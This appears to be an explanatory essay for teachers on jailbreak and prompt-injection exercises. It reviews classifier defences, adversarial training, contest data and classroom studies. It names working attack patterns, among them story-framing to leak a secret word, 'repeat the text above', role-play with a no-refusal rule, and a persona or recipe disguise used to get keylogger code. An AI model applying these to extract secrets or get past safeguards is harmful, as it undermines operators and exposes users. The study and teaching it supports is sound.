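The numbers on Carlini's slide are roughly how many tries an attacker needs. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attack takes half as long as it should, even if that is still longer than the universe will last. For computer systems, the line between secure and broken lies between a million and four billion tries. In machine learning, by his account, a defence that fails half the time counts as secure, and it counts as broken only when it fails every time. The slide is partly a joke, but it is fairly close to what Nasr and colleagues found.

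Cryptographers have good reason to be strict, because attacks improve. Barak's example was MD5, a 1991 method for computing short fingerprints of files. Researchers found a flaw in one component in 1993 and could produce two files with the same fingerprint by 2004. People dismissed the early attacks as theoretical, but in 2012 investigators discovered malware that had used the weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate.

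Carlini also distinguished a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the system, from an exploit, which is a particular way of using that weakness. His example was an attack that got an older version of ChatGPT to repeat itself, which made it output memorised training data at 150 times its normal rate. A monitor that stops the model after too many repetitions blocks that exploit, but the model has still memorised the data, and another exploit might extract it. To remove the vulnerability, the developer would have to change how the model is trained. One method, differential privacy, provably limits how much the weights can depend on any single training example, but it makes training slower and the model less useful.

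The vulnerability is that the word "lantern" is in the chatbot's prompt. Making the filter ignore spaces blocks only one exploit. A student can remove the vulnerability by keeping the word out of the prompt and having ordinary code check the players' guesses. This would spoil the game, but a company should protect a real password this way.

Carlini described a similar approach to prompt injection, in which the model that reads untrusted documents has no permission to take risky actions. An attacker may still fool that model but can't do much with it. Barak compared prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a programming error that engineers patched case by case for decades before turning to languages that prevent it.

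Developers still patch exploits all the time, and it often helps. The security company F5 describes a classifier that Anthropic added in July 2026 in response to one reported jailbreak technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests. That figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques.

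That week the students tested a more general defence, which was to let the model reason for longer. Each prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and answer the question outside them. The red team tried to make it answer "42" instead, which would mean that it had disobeyed the user rather than followed instructions too well. Simply ordering the model to answer 42 didn't work, but the success rate climbed when the team used reinforcement learning to improve a collection of attack texts.

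More reasoning reduced the attacks' success less than the students had hoped, and less than earlier research by Barak, who also works at OpenAI, had suggested. The blue team was replaying attacks the red team had already found, so attackers who could adjust their texts to the high reasoning setting might have been more successful.

### Classifiers around the model

Some defences have lasted much longer than others against determined attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic that adds two models to a chatbot. One checks the user's message. The other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it, estimating after each token how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the software stops the reply.

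Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as ways to obtain restricted chemicals. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and adds known jailbreaks to them, which should help with mismatched generalization. Using a separate classifier should also help with competing objectives, because it only judges the text. Carlini told the Harvard class that it is easier to write a reply and then judge it than to censor yourself while writing. He also called the classifiers "very much a patch".

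Anthropic tested a prototype defence by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. Here it had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person appeared to succeed, but this was because a bug let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

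This is far better evidence than a fixed test, since the participants could learn from each refusal and had a good reason to keep going. But the prototype refused many harmless requests. A more practical version raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

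People eventually found universal jailbreaks for this kind of system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports four that worked on every question in a later contest and took an average of 27 hours each to find. The system judged the message and the reply separately, and attackers had found ways to make each look harmless by itself. But attackers who disguised the content got answers from a much less capable model. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

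Anthropic's next version used one classifier to read the message and reply together. Later versions reduced the compute needed by adding a first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In the newest version, this check is a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activity, much like the harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues computed, and it takes almost no compute. The table counts an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

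| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is impressive, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious attacks are so small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The contest rules and questions also changed over time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the contest did find some for the system before it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

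One serious attack in 198,000 attempts is about one in 2¹⁷·⁶. That is far better than the one in two that Carlini attributed to machine learning on his slide, but still worse than the level at which he counts a computer system as broken. The comparison is loose because a skilled attacker's attempts aren't random guesses.

### How much effort an attack takes now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first model took ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took over seven hours and required a new attack. Still, AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method that finds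 them even in the best-defended systems.

Progress has been very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time to break them ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Open models are even harder to protect, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the classifiers.

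More capable models weren't much safer. In a public contest, differences in the models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Davies concludes that most of the improvement came from companies working on specific defences. He also thinks the problem is far from solved, because his team's attacks became more sophisticated each time the defences improved.

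*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, measures the effort of an attack in dollars. FAR.AI tested four models in July 2026, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

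The price depends on the method, which combined known techniques into a large set of attacks without adjusting to refusals. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave, puts the number of attacks at roughly 1,500 and notes that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The test is close to the fixed one used on the keyword filter, so the two failures are much more informative than the two passes. Companies have also released newer models since July, so the ranking may have changed.

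### Training against an attacker that learns

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection, while those models trained to resist it. In each round, GPT-Red gets a goal and control of one piece of text that the defending model will read, such as an email or a web page. It tries an attack and revises the text based on what the defender does, then submits a final version. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it ignores the attack and finishes its original task.

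This is adversarial training with a language model generating the attacks instead of projected gradient descent, so the attacks change as the defender improves. In a separate test, an attacker that could learn from earlier results succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent queries.

GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than people had in the same contest scenarios. Programs did worse than people in 2025, but they no longer necessarily do.

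OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and published these results in July 2026:

- GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from a 2025 contest.
- When GPT-Red made new attacks in the contest's scenarios, which were not part of its training, fewer than 4% succeeded.
- On the hardest tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task left out of GPT-5.6's training, resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

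The old human attacks alone would have made the problem look solved. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors, and the contest tests left out the additional protections in OpenAI's products. But GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6 and also supplied most of the attacks used to test it, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never looked for. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so the results provide less evidence about whether GPT-5.6 can resist jailbreaks.

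### Choosing a model for the class

If experts need hours to break the best-defended models, most students will probably fail to break them in a single lesson. They might conclude that these models are unbreakable, which a few dozen failed tries can't show. A class may therefore need an older or smaller model, or a defence with a deliberate weakness. Students may then think every chatbot is as easy to fool, but the teacher can correct this by also running the class's best attacks on a stronger model, if its provider permits such tests.

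What a student tries to extract matters as much as which model they attack. Anthropic built its classifiers to block information about weapons, so a secret word shouldn't trigger them. A student who gets "lantern" out of a leading chatbot has overcome its training to follow the developer's instructions but hasn't tested the classifiers.

In the defence half of the exercise, a teacher can score each defence twice. In the first round, the teacher tests every defence against the same list of old attacks. The students then publish their system prompts and filters, and their classmates get half an hour to attack them. Both rounds include some harmless requests. If a defence stops every attack in the first round but only 40% in the second, the student who wrote it has measured how much the fixed list overstated its strength.

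Working in a sandbox also spares students the problem of how to report a jailbreak they find by accident in a live system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

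## What students try and what they conclude from it

For the tournament at IIT Madras in India, a data science course assignment in November 2025, each of the 785 students wrote a defence and an attack of at most 100 characters each. The defence was a system prompt for gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Every system prompt ended with the same secret word, "placebo", and the attack was a single message meant to make the model reveal it. S. Anand, who designed the exercise, tested every attack against every defence. Because some students submitted identical texts, there were 730 different defences and 732 different attacks, or 534,360 pairings in all. The model leaked the word in 17,549 of them (3.3%), according to *The Command Paradox*, an analysis of the results.

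The top fifteen attacks were 2% of the total but produced about a quarter of all the leaks. The best one asked for a short story about the secret phrase, with the phrase itself at the end, and beat 443 of the 730 defences (60.7%). Several of the fifteen asked the model to fill in a blank or to begin its reply with the word. One told it to reply with the word and nothing else, which worked against 30.7% of the defences.

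### Why fixed replies won

The defences varied just as much:

| What the defence told the model to do | Share of attacks that got the word |
|---|---|
| Act as a security bot and deny access | 0.00% |
| Refuse to help | 0.07% |
| Be a helpful assistant and keep the word confidential | 8.6% |
| Help with a quiz without giving away the word | 12.1% |
| Reply in JSON, a data format | 37.6% |
| Reply as a French poet or in haiku | 45.2% |
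| Convert the word to a five-digit number | 45.2% |
| List only anagrams | 67.1% |

No attack could succeed against a defence that made the model answer every message with "HALT". The tournament tested only whether the word leaked, so students lost nothing by making their chatbot useless. But the model didn't always follow an instruction to give a fixed reply. One student told it to answer only "psyke", and the story attack still got the word.

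A student with a perfect defence won about half of their encounters even if their attack never worked. 206 students combined a perfect or nearly perfect defence with an attack that succeeded less than 20% of the time. This was a good strategy for the tournament, but it didn't require them to know much about language models.

Students could also copy defences and attacks. The most common defence, used by ten students, told the model to say "HALT". Copying was more useful in attack. Thirty attacks came from more than one student, and these succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the other 702. The most popular, used by nine students, was a well-known request to repeat the text above the message. With only thirty attacks in this group, a single one that succeeded 60.7% of the time would raise the average by about two percentage points.

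*The Command Paradox* suggests that students waited for the last day, when 76% of them submitted, so that they could copy what had worked for others. If so, waiting didn't help much, since late attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time and early ones 3.0%.

### What people try first

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study in which 92 people tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10. Of these 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused every time. Then 21 novices made small changes to the request, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. Only 11 of the 46 self-rated experts began by asking directly. Most of the experts adapted jailbreaks they already knew, and they generally got more detailed stories than the novices did.

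Starting with a direct request makes more sense when the target is a secret word. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which each player writes instructions for a model that guards a pretend bank account. The model should say "access granted" only to someone who enters the right code, and other players try to make it say so without the code. When the game opened, most players just asked. In a sample of 3,912 successful attacks, direct requests were the largest group, with 374. The difference is probably because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to refuse requests for fake news, while only another player's instructions protected a bank account.

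*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes a class in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome had two hours with Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their tasks included eliciting biased statements and uncovering a hidden word. Students used role-play or fiction in 51% of the 1,364 conversations, and 15.1% of those succeeded. Plain requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations (6.4%). Disguising the text with codes, misspellings or other languages was the least successful of the seven families of technique, at 9.4%. A model this small may have trouble reading a disguised request, just as GPT-3.5 had trouble with Base64. These figures don't show which technique is best, because the students didn't use each technique equally on each task, and one task had a success rate of 48%.

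### Whether practice helps

Public contests provide far more data than any class, although the players are volunteers and some are very experienced. In the 2023 HackAPrompt contest, over 2,800 people tried to make models abandon a task such as translation and print a set phrase (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 2023). In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a machine-learning conference, teams wrote defences for a six-character secret and then attacked one another's defences (Debenedetti, Rando et al., *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, 2024). In another contest, almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their operators' policies (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025).

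| Exercise | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice page | 560,161 prompts | 7.7% |
| Tensor Trust, to February 2024 | 415,644 attacks on other players | 7.9% |
| SaTML | 137,063 chats | 4.0% |
| Agent contest | about 1.8 million attempts | about 3.4% |
| IIT Madras | 534,360 encounters | 3.3% |
| Sapienza | 1,364 conversations | 13.6% |

The tasks are too different to rank, but most attempts at each one failed. It is fairly normal for a student to fail twenty times in a row.

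It is harder to say whether people improve. Of the prompts that HackAPrompt players finally submitted, 83.2% succeeded, but players naturally submitted prompts they had already seen work. In a 2025 contest run by two security companies, the tasks got harder. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the contest's 217 active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, these figures don't show how much players learned.

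Tensor Trust is the best place to study this because the game shows players the full text of every attack on their account. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) traced how these texts spread. When players used an attack they had already received from someone else, it succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for attacks they were the first to use. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them and 0.7% of those that had failed. In 64% of cases they copied the attack character for character.

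This is much like the copying at IIT Madras, but on a larger scale. The players as a group moved from direct requests to an elaborate role-play about a talking door, and then to a rare token that confused GPT-3.5. Individual players collected better attacks, but they could do that without knowing why any of them worked.

Players also repaired their defences. When owners came back within a week of a successful attack, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. Chen and colleagues compared attacks from before and after the change, allowing for how the same attacks did against other players. Success fell by 47 percentage points for the exact text that had beaten the owner, by 24.5 points with close variants included, and by 16.5 points with looser ones included. These figures come from somewhat different sets of attacks, but they suggest that players mostly fixed the exploit they had seen and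 left part of the vulnerability in place.

Many SaTML teams reused a few templates. The 40,878 different opening messages began in only 6,402 different ways, judging by their first 20 characters. The winning teams instead worked out how each defence operated and designed an attack for it. When a filter changed the capital letters in a reply, for example, one team had the model say whether each character was upper or lower case. The winners also used longer conversations. Of the successful chats, 15% had at least four messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of the unsuccessful ones.

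### How the instructions steer the search

What students try also depends on what the teacher tells them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how instructions affect red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Its review of 228 earlier exercises and methods found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some named one narrow risk, while others asked for any bad behaviour.

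They then took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against each of five models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

| Instructions | Attack success rate |
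|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

As the instructions named the harm more precisely, the success rate fell for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, but for psychological harm it was highest at the most specific level. The kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, not much less than the choice of model to attack (1.31).

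The attacker here was a program, and people may well respond differently. The results for examples and definitions are also weaker than the rest. Feffer and colleagues controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from, and the originals differed in other ways too.

Still, there is a hint of something similar in people. *Don't Listen To Me* deliberately gave its participants no examples, and the novices, who knew few existing jailbreaks, produced more varied prompts than the experts. Examples might therefore help a class succeed while making students' attacks more alike. A teacher could test this by giving examples to half the class, then comparing the two halves' success rates and the number of different approaches each tried.

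Scoring rules influence people as well. HackAPrompt gave double points for beating ChatGPT, and players used ChatGPT more than the default model. ChatGPT tended to add extra text after the required phrase, which made an attempt fail. One team solved this by padding its prompt with thousands of tokens, leaving the model room for only about five tokens in reply. This was a clever use of how these models work, but a student who found it would have learned more about the scoring than about safety training.

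### Treating the model as a person

Students often plead with a chatbot, flatter it or thank it, as they would a person who could grant their request. Schulhoff and colleagues looked for evidence that this helped in HackAPrompt. "Please" was one of the 50 most common words in the prompts, but it was significantly less common in the successful ones. That doesn't prove politeness hurts, because beginners may say "please" more often.

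Some successful attacks would make no sense as attempts to persuade a person. Several HackAPrompt teams got a model to print a hidden key by sending only a two-token label of the kind that comes just before a key in a document. In Tensor Trust, 304 of the 3,912 successful attacks in the sample began with the same characters repeated many times. The repetition seems to have made the model treat the defender's opening instructions as unrelated text.

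Arguments that would work on a person sometimes work on a model. In the fake news study, some novices claimed that the story would protect someone from harm, and each got at least one detailed answer. Learning from human writing or being trained to be helpful could make a model more likely to comply after such a claim, so it is a mistake to assume that it acted out of concern for anyone.

A control prompt can help separate these possibilities. Suppose a student thinks that a plea about a sick grandmother made a chatbot reveal its secret word. The student sends the request with the plea, without it, and with an equally long passage about the weather instead, using 20 new conversations for each version. If the chatbot reveals the word 12 times with the plea, 11 times with the weather passage and twice with the request alone, the extra length probably mattered more than the plea's content.

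### Generalizing from one success or one weak model

A jailbreak that works once may not work again. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts in the HackAPrompt data that worked only some of the time, even though the organisers scored entries with the models set to be as predictable as possible.

In a blog post for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, a prizewinner at the large hackers' convention DEF CON describes learning to look for more than a single success. The 2024 contest asked people to find undocumented faults in OLMo, an open language model. The documentation made statistical claims that one bad answer wouldn't contradict, for example that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups.

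The writer's first entry was an ordinary one-off jailbreak, which earned a small reward. The organisers wanted hundreds of samples for the next level. The writer noticed that the model would readily summarise laws that didn't exist, and sent in eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20 different prompts. The final version showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole type of use, which a single strange answer could not have shown. It won the prize for best single submission, and a warning about professional advice was added to the documentation.

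Success against one weak target has the same problem. At IIT Madras, a student who tried a typical attack only on the anagram defence would probably have seen it work, but the same attack would have failed against "HALT". The student could have learned little about the attack from either result. The students in Rome learned about one model with 7 billion weights, and the students in Madras about one small model with a very short system prompt.

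Students can repeat a successful attack on a second defence and on a second model from another company. Toyer and colleagues used a similar rule when they turned the Tensor Trust attacks into a test for other models, keeping an attack only if it worked on at least two of three models from different developers. If an attack works 15 times out of 20 on one model and never on the other, the student has found a weakness in the first model and would be wrong to attribute it to language models in general.

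### Trusting an explanation found afterwards

When an attack works, it is easy to think of a reason. For example, *The Command Paradox* mainly claims that politeness beat force at IIT Madras. Its introduction says that defences with many commands leaked 38% more than those with few, but in its own table, defences with three or more commands leaked less often (2.5%) than those with fewer (3.9%).

The analysis acknowledges the problem and argues that commands to give a fixed reply work, while commands not to reveal something fail. This may well be true, but the distinction came from the results, so those results can't be used to test it.

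The claim about attacks isn't much stronger. Attacks with many commands did succeed less often (1.8%, compared with 3.3% for those with few), but most of the fifteen best attacks were plain orders, and the winning story attack didn't say "please" either. The most successful style, at 19.4%, was "polite request / narrative", which combines two different things, so perhaps the stories work and the politeness is irrelevant. The explanation that politeness appeals to the model's training to be helpful applies the idea of competing objectives, but nobody tested it here.

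A class could easily test whether politeness or a story helps an attack by trying four attacks against the same 100 defences: a polite request for a story containing the word, an order for the same story, a polite request for the word alone, and an order for the word alone. The two polite versions should do better if politeness helps, and the two story versions should do better if the story helps. The students should write down which result they expect before they see any replies.

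Another check is to remove or change one part of an attack at a time. *Don't Listen To Me* did this with the most effective jailbreak in its collection, a long role-play about an unscrupulous character. Renaming the model's character made little difference, but removing either the description of the character's lack of morals or the rule against refusing cut the success rate by almost half. Someone who had only read the prompt might easily have misjudged which part mattered.

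### Counting a useless answer as a success

In Tensor Trust, an attack works only if the model's whole reply is "access granted", so a reply can look like a success and still fail. Chen and colleagues found 9,621 cases in which the model began with those words and then continued, for example by asking how it could help. They had a research assistant read a sample of these replies without knowing how the game had scored them. The assistant judged that 69% granted access and most of the others partly did.

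The players were not fooled and reused only 1.0% of these attacks, about the same rate as for ordinary failures, presumably because they could see that no money had changed hands. Most classroom exercises lack such a clear signal, so a student who asks for forbidden information and gets a confident-sounding answer may not know whether it is correct.

At SaTML, all three winning defences put fake secrets in the system prompt, so an attacker might get a convincing six-character string that wasn't the real secret. Attackers had to notice that the same string kept turning up and tell the model to ignore it.

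An answer can also be genuine but poor. In the experiment that took a role-play jailbreak apart, the researchers scored separately whether the model complied and how much detail it gave. Removing the demand for a detailed answer mainly lowered the second score. An attack can also make the model less capable, as two attacks on Claude Opus 4 did when they disguised the content to get past Anthropic's classifiers. One way to express the damage is

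share of ability lost = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

which gives 56% for one of those attacks and 34% for the other.

Students can measure how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers without asking for anything harmful. The teacher writes a system prompt that forbids the model from doing arithmetic, and the students try to get round it. They then give the same 20 sums to the jailbroken model and to a copy without the rule, and mark the answers. If the unrestricted copy gets 19 right and the jailbroken one gets 8, the attack has overcome the refusal but cut the model's accuracy by more than half. A student who only checked whether each reply contained a number would have scored the attack as a complete success.

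### Taking refusal for good values

The most secure defences at IIT Madras refused everything, including reasonable requests. Other contests had rules against this. SaTML's organisers tested each defence on ordinary questions first and accepted only 44 of 72. In Tensor Trust, a defence has to let in anyone with the right code.

A refusal may show only that someone told the model to refuse. One of the winning SaTML teams wrote in its system prompt that revealing the secret was immoral, although the secret was a random string that could harm no one. A student can test for this by reversing the rule. If the new system prompt says that sharing the word is kind and keeping it back is cruel, and the model now shares it, then the earlier refusals were obedience to the prompt. This test is only for rules in a system prompt. A refusal that comes from safety training should survive it more often, but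 even then it needn't reflect anything like a person's values. (Arditi and colleagues, after all, made a model refuse to list the benefits of yoga.)

A model can also do harm without ceasing to refuse toxic questions. According to its documentation, OLMo would refuse such questions, but it still invented laws for someone who said they were a lawyer.

A reply can begin with a refusal and still leak the secret. In the Tensor Trust sample, 221 successful attacks told the model to begin with a set phrase, usually its standard rejection, and then print its instructions. A program that only searches for apologies would count many of these leaks as safe. Students should read the whole reply or have the program search for the secret too.

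A fairer score also gives credit for useful answers. *Gandalf the Red*, whose game has collected 279,000 attacks, proposes

value of a defence = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much usefulness matters. In a class, security could be the share of attacks that fail and usefulness the share of harmless requests that get a proper answer. With λ at 0.5, the "HALT" defence scores 100% for security and 0% for usefulness, or 50% overall. The helpful assistants at IIT Madras stopped 91.4% of attacks. If they also answered 90% of harmless requests properly, they would score about 91%.

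A defence can make replies worse without causing any refusals, so somebody has to judge what a proper answer is. *Gandalf the Red* suggests comparing the length of replies with and without the defence. This measure is crude, but a class can compute it in a few minutes, and a drop from a paragraph to one line probably means the reply has lost something useful.

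## What classroom studies have measured

Contest logs record what players typed, but finding out what they understood requires questioning them, and few teachers have published results from doing so. For "Hack Your Grade", the only evidence is Bent's impressions in OpenAI's *The assignment was to hack the grader*. Most of the quantitative studies are small or measure confidence.

### Two classes that attacked models

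In a graduate cybersecurity course, 16 students spent two weeks attacking open models inside an application that looked up documents and added them to the prompt. They tried to get past the models' safety training and to extract private information. Their instructors reported in January 2026 that the students averaged 88% on a quiz at the end and that 90% felt more confident.

There was no earlier quiz for comparison, so the students may have learned a lot or may have already known most of the answers. The 90% is also a little odd for a group of 16, because 14 students would be 88% and 15 would be 94%. Perhaps only ten students answered that question and nine said yes.

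Heverin, in *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom*, asked students the same questions before and after. Heverin teaches cybersecurity at the Baldwin School, a girls' school in Pennsylvania, and studied a class of 12 in autumn 2025. After a demonstration of prompt injection, the girls spent several weeks attacking different models and recording the results in a spreadsheet. (By Willison's test most of these attacks were jailbreaks, since the girls wanted code that safety training teaches models to refuse.) They answered ten questions about their confidence at the start and again at the end. These are three of the averages:

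| Confidence that they could | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| test a prompt injection successfully | 1.08 | 4.75 |
| describe types of prompt injection that work | 1.00 | 4.75 |
| go on to develop other types | 1.08 | 4.58 |

If the lowest rating was 1, an average of 1.08 means that eleven girls chose 1 and one chose 2. A rise this large isn't luck, even with 12 students. But most of them had probably never heard of prompt injection, and the opening demonstration alone would have let them describe a few types. Another survey between the demonstration and the girls' own attacks would have shown how much they learned from attacking.

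The girls' prompts also changed, which is better evidence than a rating. At first they asked directly for a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. Later, one girl posed as a confused grandmother, and another put the request in the middle of a brownie recipe. One said she had come up with many of the successful strategies herself. They had clearly become better attackers, though a student can learn that a persona works without understanding why.

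They also noticed that an attack could work on one model and fail on another. One girl wondered, apparently even after weeks of attacks, why some models "have higher security than others". The four ideas partly answer her question.

Some of the girls came to distrust safeguards. One said that many of the tools were "way too easy to trick", and another worried about what a malicious person might do with them. The criticism was fair for the models they had tested, although experts need hours to break the best-defended ones. Heverin takes the girls' unease as a sign that ethical responsibility grows with skill. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of what students told the teacher running the project, such as "I am very ethical, so everything is okay." Heverin acknowledges that students may have adjusted their answers for their teacher, and that a class of 12 is too small to generalize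 from.

The Taiwanese contest with ten teams and five flags might have supplied a larger sample, but nobody tested the players. *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models* says that its platform highlights the effectiveness of learning by experience and that its challenges develop skills such as logical reasoning. Its evaluation, however, covers only how well the chatbot followed its rules, whether larger models did better than smaller ones (they did) and whether the software could handle all the teams at once.

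### Gains without attacking anything

A computer science course at Virginia Tech covered some of the same topics without an attack exercise. In *Thinking Before Prompting*, Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) asked its students at the start and end of the semester what the security concerns about language models were. In between, the students had lectures on privacy, the limits of safety mechanisms and prompt injection, built a chatbot that imitated a well-known computing figure, and read about lawsuits over chatbots used by minors. The researchers sorted answers from 244 students into 17 categories, assigning each answer to at most two.

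By the end, fewer students said they didn't know, and more mentioned leaks of data or personal information. Students also mentioned prompt injection and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) for the first time. One student who had first answered "I'm not sure" wrote at the end that specific prompts could get past a model's guardrails. The student had learned this without a jailbreak exercise, which demonstrates the same fact.

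The categories record what students mentioned, whether or not they understood it. Another student wrote at the end that language models store users' chats in a cache and learn from them until someone deletes the cache. That answer is more specific than "I'm not sure" but badly muddled, since chatting with a model doesn't change its weights. Two of the researchers coded the answers separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they didn't calculate how often they had agreed. The final survey came weeks after the relevant lectures, so students may have picked up some of the vocabulary elsewhere.

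*Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week AI safety course without coding labs at a Japanese university. The students heard lectures and guest talks, discussed failures of AI systems in groups and wrote plans for evaluating a risk. Of the 35 students, 19 filled in an anonymous survey at the end. Sixteen of the 19 (84%) said they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aim for reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all.

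The share for the whole class could be anywhere from 46% to 91%, depending on how many of the 16 students who didn't answer achieved the aim. Phan and colleagues point out that satisfied students may have been more likely to answer, and that a single survey at the end can't show that the course caused any gains. Some students wanted more technical work, so the teachers are considering demonstrations of five to eight minutes in which the instructor carries out, for example, a prompt injection.

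### Why these surveys can't isolate the attacks

The Baldwin students attacked models, but they also saw a demonstration and had weeks of a teacher's attention. What a before-and-after survey measures is the total:

change in the attacking class = effect of teaching + effect of attacking + everything else

"Everything else" includes news stories, familiarity with the questions and the wish to please a teacher. The courses at Virginia Tech and in Japan suggest that students can report gains even when the middle term is zero. But nobody can subtract those courses' results from Baldwin's, because the students, teaching and questions differed.

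The way to isolate the attacks is to give a second class the same teaching and have it watch attacks instead of making them. If chance decides which students go into which class, the other terms cancel on average:

difference between the classes = effect of attacking − effect of watching

Confidence would be a poor measure of what students have learned. A student who has successfully attacked a weak chatbot has good reason to feel confident about doing it again, but may still wrongly believe that the chatbot gave in because it felt sorry for them.

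*Aware but Unprepared* (2025) describes a way to measure how students respond when an AI coding assistant suggests insecure code. The instructor gives them programming tasks and the assistant, without warning them about these suggestions. In one task, the assistant recommends a setting that can let an attacker run commands on the computer. Students can accept, change or ignore the suggestion, and the instructor analyses the code they hand in. They see a report on their code and answer questions about their security awareness only after that analysis. Because nobody has told them to look for a flaw, their code shows whether they check for one unprompted. A quiz might not show this, because a student who scores well may still paste in insecure code.

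### Attack exercises in computer security

Teachers of computer security have argued for years about whether students should learn to attack. Mink (2009) tested this in a controlled experiment, reported in the German doctoral thesis *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*. In March 2007, Mink ran two three-day courses at RWTH Aachen University on the same topics, one with exercises that emphasised attacks and the other with exercises that emphasised protective measures. Over 100 people applied for at most 48 places. Mink grouped the chosen students by whether they had more or less prior knowledge, then randomly assigned them to the courses. About 40 took part.

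At the end of the course, each student received a computer on which Mink had planted 12 security holes and configuration errors. They had to find and fix these and complete three other tasks, for up to 15 points. Students in the attack course averaged 6.11 points, and those in the defence course averaged 5.70.

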